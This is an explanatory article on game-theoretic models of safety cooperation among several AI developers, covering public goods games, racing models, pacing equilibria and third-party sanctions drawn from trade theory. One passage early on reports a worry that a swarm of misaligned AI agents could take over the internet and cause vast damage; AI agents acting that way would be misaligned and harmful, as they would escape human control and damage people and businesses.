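# Sustaining safety cooperation among three or more AI developers when two-party agreements fail

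## What is the cooperation problem among several AI developers?

AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They cooperate on safety when each gives up money, computing power or time to lower a risk they all share. Every developer may prefer that all of them do this rather than none, yet each may still do best by leaving it to the others. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, and pollution is the textbook case. The problem became practical for AI on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

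### Who pays for safety and who benefits

A developer can research how to make models behave as intended, and publish the results. It can test a model for dangerous behaviour before release and hold the model back if the tests go badly. It can also develop more slowly, so that research and testing have time to keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this last option pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and says it does not mean halting training.

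Other developers get much of the benefit of one developer's safety work. Rivals can copy a safety method once someone publishes it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei counts on them to do so. Testing and delay also help others by preventing accidents, though this benefit is harder to see. In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the victims would not be customers of the developer responsible. Rival developers would suffer too, since the public would probably trust all of them less.

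The cost, by contrast, stays with whoever does the work. Anthropic put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, and OpenAI said that its own pause in September came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), is an early statement of the problem for AI companies. They point out that testing and research cost money, but lost time may cost more. The first company to market can win customers who then find it expensive to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and talent. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut their safety work to catch up. In this "race to the bottom",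 the companies end up roughly where they would have stood anyway, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

The argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not, because late entrants can learn from the leader's research, and some studies find that they often do better. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling.

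A company that cared only about profit would still do some safety work, because customers pay more for products that work and courts can make it pay for harm. The cooperation problem concerns additional safety work that is worth the cost for everyone combined, but not for the developer paying for it. Drug companies also benefit from moving quickly, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. They judged these forces weaker in AI, where customers can hardly tell how safe a system is and regulators struggle to find out.

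### A public goods game with three developers

A public goods game is a group game in which each player's contribution benefits everyone but costs the contributor more than it returns to them. Suppose three developers can each spend 10 units on safety, and each unit spent returns 0.5 to every developer, including the one that spent it. Each unit therefore produces a total benefit of 1.5, but the developer that spent it gets back only 0.5.

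If all three developers spend, the total is 30, and each receives 15 and nets 5 after its own cost. If only two spend, the total is 20 and each of the three receives 10, so the two that spent break even and the third gains 10. If nobody spends, everyone gets 0. The table gives one developer's net payoff in every case.

| Other developers who spend | Net payoff if it spends 10 | Net payoff if it spends nothing |
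|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 10 |
| One | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | −5 | 0 |

In each row, spending nothing leaves a developer with exactly 5 more. A developer that thinks only about the present round therefore keeps its 10, whatever it expects the others to do. All three reason this way and end up with 0, when each could have had 5. A free rider is a developer that benefits from the others' spending without spending anything itself, and defecting means not spending when spending is expected.

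Cooperation is easier in this example than in a real race in at least one respect. A defector here gains only the money it saved, whereas in a race it would also pull ahead of its rivals, and Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leaders are close together. The example also covers only safety spending. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the paper, developers "cooperate" by taking appropriate precautions and continue to compete in everything else. That distinguishes safety cooperation from a price cartel, in which companies solve their own collective action problem at their customers' expense.

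### What changes when the game repeats

Developers face this choice with every model they train, so if one free-rides in this round, the others may respond in the next. How much a developer cares about that response depends on its discount factor, *d*, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At *d* = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

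Suppose all three developers adopt the harshest simple rule: spend as long as everyone else has spent, and if anyone ever fails to, stop for good. A developer that keeps to this gets 5 in every round, which is worth

5 + 5*d* + 5*d*² + … = 5/(1 − *d*).

A developer that defects gets 10 once and then 0 in every later round. Keeping the rule is at least as good when 5/(1 − *d*) ≥ 10, or *d* ≥ 0.5. The others have no reason to back out of the threat, because a developer that kept spending alone would get −5 a round.

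Even a company that plans years ahead may fall short of the required 0.5, because *d* also depends on the chance that there will be a next round. If a developer values the next round at 0.9 of the present one but sees only a 50% chance that the race will still be open by then, its effective *d* is 0.45, too low for the threat to hold it back. The race could end, for example, if one developer pulled far enough ahead to stop caring what the others do. Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that if AI progress is fast enough, responsible development may be more like a game played once, with less incentive to cooperate.

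The calculation also assumes that the others notice a defection at once. If a defector can skip its spending for two rounds before anyone finds out, it collects 10 twice, and deterrence then requires *d*² ≥ 0.5, or a *d* of at least about 0.71. With four rounds of concealment, *d* must be at least about 0.84. Outsiders cannot easily see how much care went into a model. Askell and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their analysis, which assumes that companies understand each other's actions perfectly, although there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

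### Factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues model the simplest case, in which two companies each either cooperate or defect. Cooperating is rational for a company if its expected value, given how likely the company thinks the other is to cooperate, is higher than that of defecting. Five changes can make cooperation rational: more trust that the other company will cooperate, larger gains when both cooperate, smaller losses from cooperating when the other defects, smaller gains from defecting when the other cooperates, and larger losses when both defect.

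In a single round of the three-developer game, trust makes no difference, because a developer gains 5 more by defecting whatever the others do. Trust matters when the game is repeated. Suppose that *d* = 0.8 and that the other two will either both follow the rule or both spend nothing. Lasting cooperation is then worth 25, while a developer that spends in the first round and finds itself alone loses 5 and stops. Spending is the better choice if the developer thinks the others are more than 25% likely to follow the rule. At *d* = 0.6 it has to be more than two-thirds sure, and at exactly 0.5 it has to be certain. The condition derived above is therefore a minimum, which applies only to developers who already trust each other completely.

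Exposure is the 5 that a developer loses by spending alone. If it could cut that loss to 2, for example by noticing sooner and stopping partway through the round, the confidence it needs at *d* = 0.8 would fall from 25% to about 12%. Larger shared gains lower the minimum *d*, which drops from one half to one third if the return per unit is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Larger shared losses also lower it. The minimum would again be one third if every developer lost 5 to accidents in a round without any safety spending.

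OpenAI illustrates some of the factors with cases from other industries. A maker of USB connectors gains little by ignoring the USB standard, because its product would fit almost nothing. Electronics firms that switched to lead-free solder to comply with European rules had little to fear from competitors that did not switch, because those competitors could not sell in the EU. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, American nuclear operators set up and funded a private inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because a failure at one plant harmed every operator.

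The connector case probably applies least well to AI. A model that skipped its safety tests runs just as well on a customer's computer as one that passed them, so the advantage from cheating remains unless someone acts to reduce it.

### Why ending cooperation is a blunt threat

In the repeated game, developers can punish a defector only by stopping their own spending on safety. Suppose that developer A defects while B and C keep spending. A gets 10, and B and C get 0 each. If B then retaliates by withdrawing its own 10, A's payoff falls to 5, as B intended, but C's also falls, from 0 to −5, even though C never stopped spending. B's payoff rises from 0 to 5.

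So when B retaliates by cutting its safety spending, it hurts C, which kept the agreement, exactly as much as the developer that broke it, and B profits from doing so. C sees only that a second developer has stopped spending, so it cannot tell whether B is defending the agreement or free riding. Either way, C does better if it stops too. The public, whose interests the payoffs leave out, then faces three developers neglecting safety instead of one.

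Because the benefit of safety work is shared, B cannot withhold it from A without also withholding it from C. A targeted sanction, a penalty that falls only on the rule-breaker, avoids this difficulty. Defecting gains a developer 5 in any round, so a guaranteed penalty of more than 5 leaves it worse off even if the game is never repeated. B and C can keep spending on safety while A is penalized. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and doing so will usually reduce their own payoff.

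### Norms and third parties

A norm is an expected behaviour backed by expected penalties. Testing before release is a norm among developers if each expects the others to test and expects to be penalised for skipping the tests itself. A public pledge alone can create the expectation of testing, but not of a penalty. In a game with the payoffs above, a developer that expects no penalty has no selfish reason to keep the pledge.

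The penalty can come from whoever the breach harmed or from a third party, meaning anyone the breach did not directly harm. For AI, that third party could be another developer or an outside body.

Developers in the same agreement are also competitors in the same race. In the pure public goods game, no member is quite a bystander, because A's defection lowers B's and C's payoffs by 5 each. A broken promise that directly harms only one member is a clearer case. Suppose B tells A about a dangerous flaw in B's models on the understanding that A will share its own findings, but A doesn't. C has lost nothing directly. If C still penalises A, for instance by refusing to share C's findings with it, that is third-party punishment. C may have mixed motives, because anything that sets A back helps C in the race.

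An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent inspector, is not competing in the race, so it has no position to protect. But it may know much less than the companies it oversees, and Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate, which limits what any one country's regulator can do. An outside body can also work with one that the industry created. The nuclear industry created its operators' institute, but the institute has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose meaningful sanctions. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme for regulating itself, had no such arrangement. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be one reason most observers consider it less successful than the institute.

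## Why do agreements between two developers fail, and when do they hold?

A two-party agreement is enforced only by the two developers who make it. It may fail because one of them breaks it, or because a third developer that never signed keeps racing while both comply. Closer monitoring helps with the first problem, but it does not slow down the third developer.

### Broken promises

An agreement between two developers can hold without outside enforcement if the one that gets cheated can make cheating unprofitable by withdrawing its own safety spending. Whether it can do so depends partly on its size. Suppose that A and B are the only developers, and that each unit either of them spends on safety returns 0.8 to both. If each spends 10, each nets 6 a round. A developer that cheats by spending nothing gets 8 once and nothing afterwards, because the other stops spending too. The agreement therefore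 holds at any discount factor *d* of 0.25 or more. Now suppose that B is a small company that can spend only 4. A then nets 1.2 a round by keeping the agreement and gets 3.2 once by breaking it. A now needs a *d* of at least 0.625 to keep the agreement, because B has less spending to withdraw.

Retaliation also deters less if a developer can hide its breach for a few rounds, and it is useless once one developer has won the race.

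### Races with a finishing line

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built an early model of a finite race, in which every developer has to complete a fixed number of steps. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move at a higher speed, *s*. The fastest developer gets a small benefit in each round, the first to finish gets a large prize, and developers that tie share what they win. A developer that is unsafe throughout loses all its earnings with probability *p*. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe developer in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

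In a long race, the small benefits add up, so developers do well if they stay safe or if they start out safe and then copy their rival. In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else, and a developer that starts out safe and copies an unsafe rival from the second round onwards never catches up after falling behind in the first.

In a short race, developers as a group do better if all are safe, as long as *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, in which case safe behaviour prevails only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two bounds are 0.33 and 0.78. When *p* is between these bounds, all the developers would prefer that everyone be safe, but unsafe behaviour prevails. When *p* is below 0.33, they are better off taking the risk, and regulation would only make them worse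 off.

The 3 in the second bound comes from having developers compete in pairs. When three developers race and each is equally likely to face zero, one or two unsafe rivals, the same comparison gives 5.5. This raises the upper bound to about 0.88, so the dilemma covers more cases.

Han and colleagues begin by assuming that a setback hits only the unsafe developer, though they report that sharing the damage among all developers does not change the results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about shared risk in races with a substantial prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later. In these races, a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter developers, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy a system at an expected loss. Verifying each other's research slows the race at first but makes it unstable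 near the end, when one side may break out and try to win.

### Two developers that can hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that compete indefinitely, and the one that is behind still earns money. At every moment, each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do.

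There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable developer stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. The hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, stays the same or increases as capability rises further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain too capable for the current state of safety.

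Before a disaster, a developer's profit is e^(α*x* − β*y*), where *x* is its own capability and *y* is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. When racing, both always go at full speed. If they are pacing, developers with equal capability move along the threshold at speed *g*. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh ask which of these patterns is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains if it alone departs from the pattern. The answer depends on two cutoffs, which are easiest to see when the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold.

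Profits grow at the rate α − β if both developers race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to their growth but exposes them to the hazard, and both prefer to race when the hazard is below that figure, which is the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff applies to a developer slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. Slowing down reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)α, and the rival's progress hurts it either way. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

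With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Racing an equilibrium? | Pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

When the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The same cutoffs then apply. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because developers that keep to the threshold give up less growth. At *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps agreements hold if the hazard rises with distance, since patient developers give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

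Two developers can restrain each other without a regulator or any other third party. Pacing is an equilibrium whenever both would earn at least as much by pacing together as by racing together. This result is much more hopeful than that of the repeated safety game, where two impatient developers can fail to keep a promise that both want. The results differ because each developer here sees the other's speed continuously, so one that accelerates gains almost nothing before its rival does the same.

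Below the lower cutoff, the developers don't want to make a promise. The public might well want them to, but the model includes only the developers' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about losses to everyone else.

The middle row of the table is probably the most interesting for anyone drafting an agreement. Both developers prefer pacing there, but each should race if it expects the other to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an equivalent hazard of 0.9, a developer with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival races throughout, and 0.3448 if it races too. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to rule out slowing down alone. An agreement can help here even without an enforcer, because it gives each side a reason to expect the other to pace.

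Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, and even developers that follow the pacing strategy keep racing. The model also leaves out the problem of developers free-riding on each other's safety research, because its safety threshold rises by itself.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

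AI developers have unreleased AI systems in-house. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a rival sees a new capability only when its owner deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*. A developer that secretly starts to race therefore builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too, but no faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap, and the developer that cheated keeps earning higher profits until disaster strikes.

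If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, just as it did with no lag. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth the lead. Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag.

That maximum is very sensitive to the hazard. Several of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations use α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With these values and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but reducing the hazard by a third reduces the maximum lag by a factor of about seven.

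Developers can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, which would work inside a company and track its research. The evaluator would only have to shorten the lag before a rival learns of the company's progress, because the rival would do any punishing itself.

### Kept promises that cover too little

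If A and B keep their promise but a third developer, C, spends nothing, the public is still safer than if nobody had spent anything. But in the safety game with a return of 0.5 to each developer, A and B only break even, and C gets the whole surplus of 10.

C's absence also makes the promise harder to enforce between A and B. If A breaks it, A gets 5 once and 0 from then on, which is better than 0 in every round however patient A is. B can't deter this, because the worst it can do is return A to the 0 that A was already getting. With a return of 0.6, A and B each net 2 per round by keeping the promise, and a cheat gets 6 once. The promise then holds only if *d* is at least two thirds, compared with one third if C joins. C's absence can therefore lead A and B to break a promise they would have kept if C had joined.

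A third developer could do even more damage in Fudenberg and Koh's setting, because the hazard depends only on the most capable model. If C raced at the frontier, A and B would not lower the risk at all by slowing down, and they would lose profits while they held back.

### Three developers and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race among three developers. The race starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before models reach each new level of capability.

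One of the three developers wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its chances. A developer that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any of the three wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

A developer will accept one more month of delay only if the delay makes the world sufficiently safer. Gan measures this safety gain as a cut in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole race. If one rule bound all three developers and maximised their joint payoff, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough, because it would just compensate them for waiting a month. A racing developer requires a cut of 0.083, 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, which triples the required cut from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The prospect of losing the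 prize adds the other 0.075.

| Who holds back | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of race (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, three developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One of three | 0.06% for one, 35% for its rivals | – | 57% |
| All three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

When one developer cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get from a common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to the slow pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that does not limit the pace of development.

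These figures describe a scenario and, as Gan makes clear, are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and chose how much a head start matters so that the model would reproduce this. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and only the 69 months is a result. If the race takes 36 months at full speed, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the rule lowers it to about 4%, and a racing developer requires 6.9 times as much safety per month of delay as the rule does, instead of 33 times.

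The common rule is also extreme, because limiting capability research to 0.06% of computing power almost stops it. Developers might accept this only in a model that leaves out the money they make from customers along the way. The case with at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it still has a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Competition for the prize accounts for much of the racing. If a lottery decided who got the prize, the three developers would put only 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12%, even without a rule on speed. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. It closes only 39% if Gan first makes each developer count all the hazard it adds, so the contest explains only part of the racing. Splitting the winnings equally would have the same effect as the lottery, since a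 developer's speed would no longer affect its expected share.

Gan describes one other way to reach the slow pace, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's models, so each would bear the full hazard it added. In practice, developers publish late and incompletely, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

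### Do more rivals make the race worse?

In Gan's scenario, two racing developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three developers, these figures rise to 50% and 75%. With four or five, the share going to capability research reaches 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

Having more rivals can also make developers less likely to follow one that slows down. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a more hopeful finding by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. When *N* developers are level in a race and one slows down a little, the others follow only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2)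 times what a developer keeps if it survives without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The condition always holds with two developers, but the prize has to be more than 3 times as large with three developers and more than 8 times as large with four.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) agree with Gan about the effect of the number of rivals, but propose a different mechanism in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach AGI, a general AI that performs at or beyond human level. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

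*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser technology is more likely to win, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest player's choice. A stricter player therefore lowers its chance of winning without making the world safer, so it relaxes its restrictions until all players are equally loose.

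The developer that values winning most, relative to avoiding catastrophe, determines how much restraint can last. If it would break away from a given level of restraint, that level cannot hold, however cautious the others are. So two careful developers who make an agreement cannot sustain more restraint than the least careful developer outside it would accept.

But in this model, adding players beyond two makes the race safer. Polborn gives a formula for the case in which risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad for a player as winning is good. If a stronger technology gives only a moderate advantage, the formula gives a chance of catastrophe of 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. If a small edge nearly decides the contest, the figures are 42%, 39% and 32%. These are the best outcomes the players can sustain,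 but dropping all restrictions is also an equilibrium for any number of players.

Polborn is an author of both papers, so their disagreement probably comes from the models' assumptions rather than from temperament. The models differ in who bears the risk. In the 2025 model, a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's bears the full danger, because it dies in the catastrophe no matter how many others die with it. Each additional rival also makes it less likely that loosening restrictions slightly will be enough to win. In the 2026 model, players must divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas a player that shows restraint in the 2025 model gives up only the chance to win.

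Gan's model can be compared with the 2025 one more exactly. Gan normally assumes that each of *N* developers contributes 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so that a developer counts less and less of it as rivals join. In a variant, Gan keeps the hazard per developer fixed. The incentive to go faster in order to win is then proportional to the same expression as in Polborn's model,

(*N* − 1)*q* / (*N*² + *Nq*),

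where *q* is the prize divided by what a surviving loser keeps. The table gives its value for two to five developers. In the last row, the expression is multiplied by *N* to reflect Gan's usual assumption.

| Assumptions | *N* = 2 | *N* = 3 | *N* = 4 | *N* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1, the largest prize for which Polborn states the result | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| *q* = 3, as in Gan, with fixed hazard per developer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
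| *q* = 3, with each developer contributing 1/*N* of the hazard | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.50 |

The larger prize has a small effect, making three developers slightly worse than two. Most of the disagreement comes from the last row, where each developer takes into account a shrinking share of the danger.

Total risk can rise even when each developer's incentive weakens. In Gan's variant with fixed hazard per developer, it rises as the number of developers grows from one to five, because a catastrophe can start at any of them. In Polborn's model, by contrast, five equally lax players are no more dangerous than one.

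Which model is right probably depends on the kind of danger. If a certain level of capability is unsafe no matter who builds it, the most reckless developer determines the overall risk, as in Polborn's model. If catastrophes come from accidents that can happen at one company and not at another, the companies' risks add up, as in Gan's model. An agreement between two of three developers helps much more in the second case, because they remove their own share of the risk even if the third keeps racing.

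## How can developers who were not wronged make an agreement hold?

When two developers cannot deter each other from cheating, a third developer in the agreement can sometimes deter them by threatening to punish a breach that did not harm it. Whether this works depends more on how unevenly the benefits of cooperation are split within each pair than on the third developer's size.

### Three exchanges that fail one by one

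Suppose developers A, B and C swap reports of incidents in which their models behaved dangerously. Each pair has its own exchange, and a developer can send a report to one partner while withholding it from the other. Each round, A gains 1 from its exchange with B and 6 from its exchange with C. B gains 1 from C and 6 from A, while C gains 1 from A and 6 from B. A developer that cheats a partner, by taking its report and sending back nothing useful, makes a one-time gain of 4.

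Suppose also that the discount factor *d* is 0.75. If a benefit of *v* stops from the next round onwards, the loss is

*v*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *vd*/(1 − *d*) = 3*v*.

| Exchange | Partner that loses 3 if it ends | Partner that loses 18 if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| B and C | B | C |
| C and A | C | A |

In each exchange, one partner gains 4 by cheating and loses only 3. So A cheats B, B cheats C and C cheats A. All three exchanges break down, although together they would have given each developer 7 a round.

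Now suppose the three developers agree that if one cheats either partner, both partners will stop exchanging with it. A developer that cheats then loses 3 + 18 = 21. Since it will lose both exchanges anyway, it may as well cheat both partners, which gains it 8. That is much less than 21, so all three keep the agreement.

If A cheats B, the third party, C, is far better placed than B to punish A. B must give up 6 a round to lower A's payoff by 1, while C gives up 1 a round to lower it by 6.

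### Why a bigger threat is not enough

The joint threat works, but not because it is bigger than the victim's threat alone. Suppose every exchange is worth 1 to both partners. Each two-party agreement fails as before, because a developer gains 4 by cheating and loses only 3 when the exchange ends. If a breach ends both of its exchanges, the developer loses 6, which would be enough to deter it from cheating one partner. But it would then cheat both partners, because the gain of 8 still exceeds the loss of 6.

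The general condition is short enough to prove here. Let *k* = *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 3 in the example, and let *g* be the gain from cheating one partner. Each developer has one exchange worth *w* a round and another worth *s*, where *s* is at least as large as *w*. If only victims punish, all the exchanges hold when *kw* ≥ *g*, since the exchange worth less is the one at risk. If everyone punishes, they hold when *k*(*w* + *s*) ≥ 2*g*, which is the same as

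*ks* − *g* ≥ *g* − *kw*.

The left side is the slack in the stronger relation, or how much more the developer would lose than gain by cheating there. The right side is the shortfall in the weaker relation. In the A-B-C example, the slack is 14 and the shortfall is 1. When *w* = *s*, a shortfall in one relation means an equal shortfall in the other, so there is no slack to move.

Third parties therefore compensate for an uneven spread of benefits but do not create deterrence of their own. If the same 7 a round were split evenly, at 3.5 from each partner, a developer that cheated would lose 10.5, and each pair could sustain its agreement without a third party.

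In *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation*, Bendor and Mookherjee (1990) proved that third-party sanctions add nothing if the players are all alike and their relations are separable, meaning that what happens in one relation does not affect payoffs in another. They also studied an asymmetric game in which such sanctions do help. Maggi (1999) traces the negative result to their paper in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*.

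Separability, meaning that the gains from cheating each partner simply add up, matters as much as symmetry. In the control case, suppose that cheating one partner still gains 4 but cheating both gains only 5. This might happen if a second report takes more effort than the first, because a developer can prepare one with spare staff but has to take engineers off other work to prepare another. Skipping one report then saves most of what skipping both would save. Victims alone still cannot deter cheating, because a single victim's punishment takes away only 3, less than the 4 gained by cheating one partner. A joint threat can deter it, because punishment by both partners takes away 6, more than the 5 gained by cheating both. If the second report instead takes less effort, because most of the work goes into a report that both partners can use, the main temptation is to cheat both. Both victims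 would punish that anyway, so a promise of third-party punishment adds nothing.

Partners may also be substitutes for each other. If B cuts A off but C's reports cover much of the same ground, A loses little. Maggi describes the same problem in trade, where an offender embargoed by only one country sells more to the others. Losing both partners can then hurt A more than twice as much as losing one, so a joint threat by B and C to cut A off helps even if all three developers are alike.

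### Moving power between relations

Maggi's model has three countries that trade in pairs. Each country gains by taxing its imports, but all three would be better off under free trade. The stronger country in a pair is the one that would lose less, or even gain, if the two had a trade war. Each country is stronger than one partner and weaker than the other, so they form a ring in which A is stronger than B, B is stronger than C, and C is stronger than A.

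Maggi compares a world in which only the victim sees a violation with one in which an institution tells every country. The institution cannot punish anyone itself, so it helps only by enabling third countries to punish. It lets the countries sustain lower tariffs overall if the pairs are unbalanced, but the gain is small when the imbalance is small, and there is none when the pairs are balanced. Maggi adds that if informing third countries costs more than informing the victim, it is worthwhile only when the imbalance is large enough.

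The extreme case is a ring of three countries in which each imports only from one neighbour and exports only to the other. Each would win a trade war with its supplier, because the supplier imports nothing from it and so has nothing to tax in return. As a result, no pair can lower its tariffs at all, but the three together can if they use third-party enforcement.

Pooling enforcement also shifts the larger concession from the weaker partner to the stronger one. When countries enforce agreements in pairs, the weaker partner concedes more because it has more to lose. In the model, stronger countries accept the shift because each of them is the weaker partner in another partnership.

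This may be the hardest part to carry over to AI, because one developer could be ahead of all its rivals and need nobody's protection. Maggi covers this case in an extension where one country is stronger than all the others, but the strongest country changes over time. The leader enforces the rules for everyone now in return for help after it loses its lead. The leader benefits less as its lead becomes more secure, so a developer that expects to win the race has little reason to join.

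There is little evidence that this happens among real countries. Maggi lists eight trade disputes between 1949 and 1995 in which a stronger country gave way to weaker ones. In the last, the United States dropped a restriction on textiles a few months after Costa Rica complained. He suggests that the stronger countries feared damaging their reputation with other countries, but he calls this interpretation debatable, and he picked the cases to illustrate the idea. When Maggi wrote, no group of members had ever openly imposed joint sanctions under the trade system, which is consistent with the threat of sanctions either working perfectly or not existing.

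### How much should third parties punish?

A third party does not have to punish as hard as the victim does. If B cuts A off for good, A loses 3, so C only has to add a loss of 1 to cancel A's gain of 4 from cheating. C can do this by withholding its reports for a single round, which makes A lose 4.5. If B cheats A instead, C does not need to do anything, because B already stands to lose 18.

Maggi proves that, among his trading countries, third-party sanctions are necessary only when a stronger country violates an agreement with a weaker one, and that increasing their severity beyond a certain point adds nothing. If honest behaviour occasionally looks like a violation, countries will sometimes punish an innocent partner, and harsher sanctions make these mistakes more damaging. If punishing also hurts third countries slightly more than it hurts the victim, the best third-party sanction is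 the mildest one that works. With many countries, each one's share of the punishment becomes negligible, but there are probably too few leading AI developers for that to happen.

### Why expulsion for good undermines itself

A permanent punishment creates another problem in the A-B-C example. If B and C expel A for good, B's only remaining exchange is with C, where cheating gains B 4 and loses it 3. The fear of losing A's reports, worth 6 a round, had kept B honest towards C. With A gone, B cheats C, and the last exchange ends too.

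C can foresee this. If it expelled A, it would lose both A's reports, worth 1 a round, and B's, worth 6. C would do better to overlook what A did to B, and if A expects that, the threat of expulsion does not deter A.

Maggi considers permanent sanctions credible because no country gains by cutting its tariffs against a partner that keeps its own high. That explains why a broken relation stays broken, but not why the two remaining countries would keep cooperating. The three developers could agree that any breach ends every exchange. No developer gains by sharing once the others have stopped, and A would still lose 21. But C, which A never cheated, would lose just as much, and B and C would have good reason to make an exception for their own exchange.

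A temporary suspension avoids most of this. Suppose B and C suspend A for three rounds and then readmit it. If A cheats both partners, it now loses 7(*d* + *d*² + *d*³), or about 12.1, which is still more than 8.

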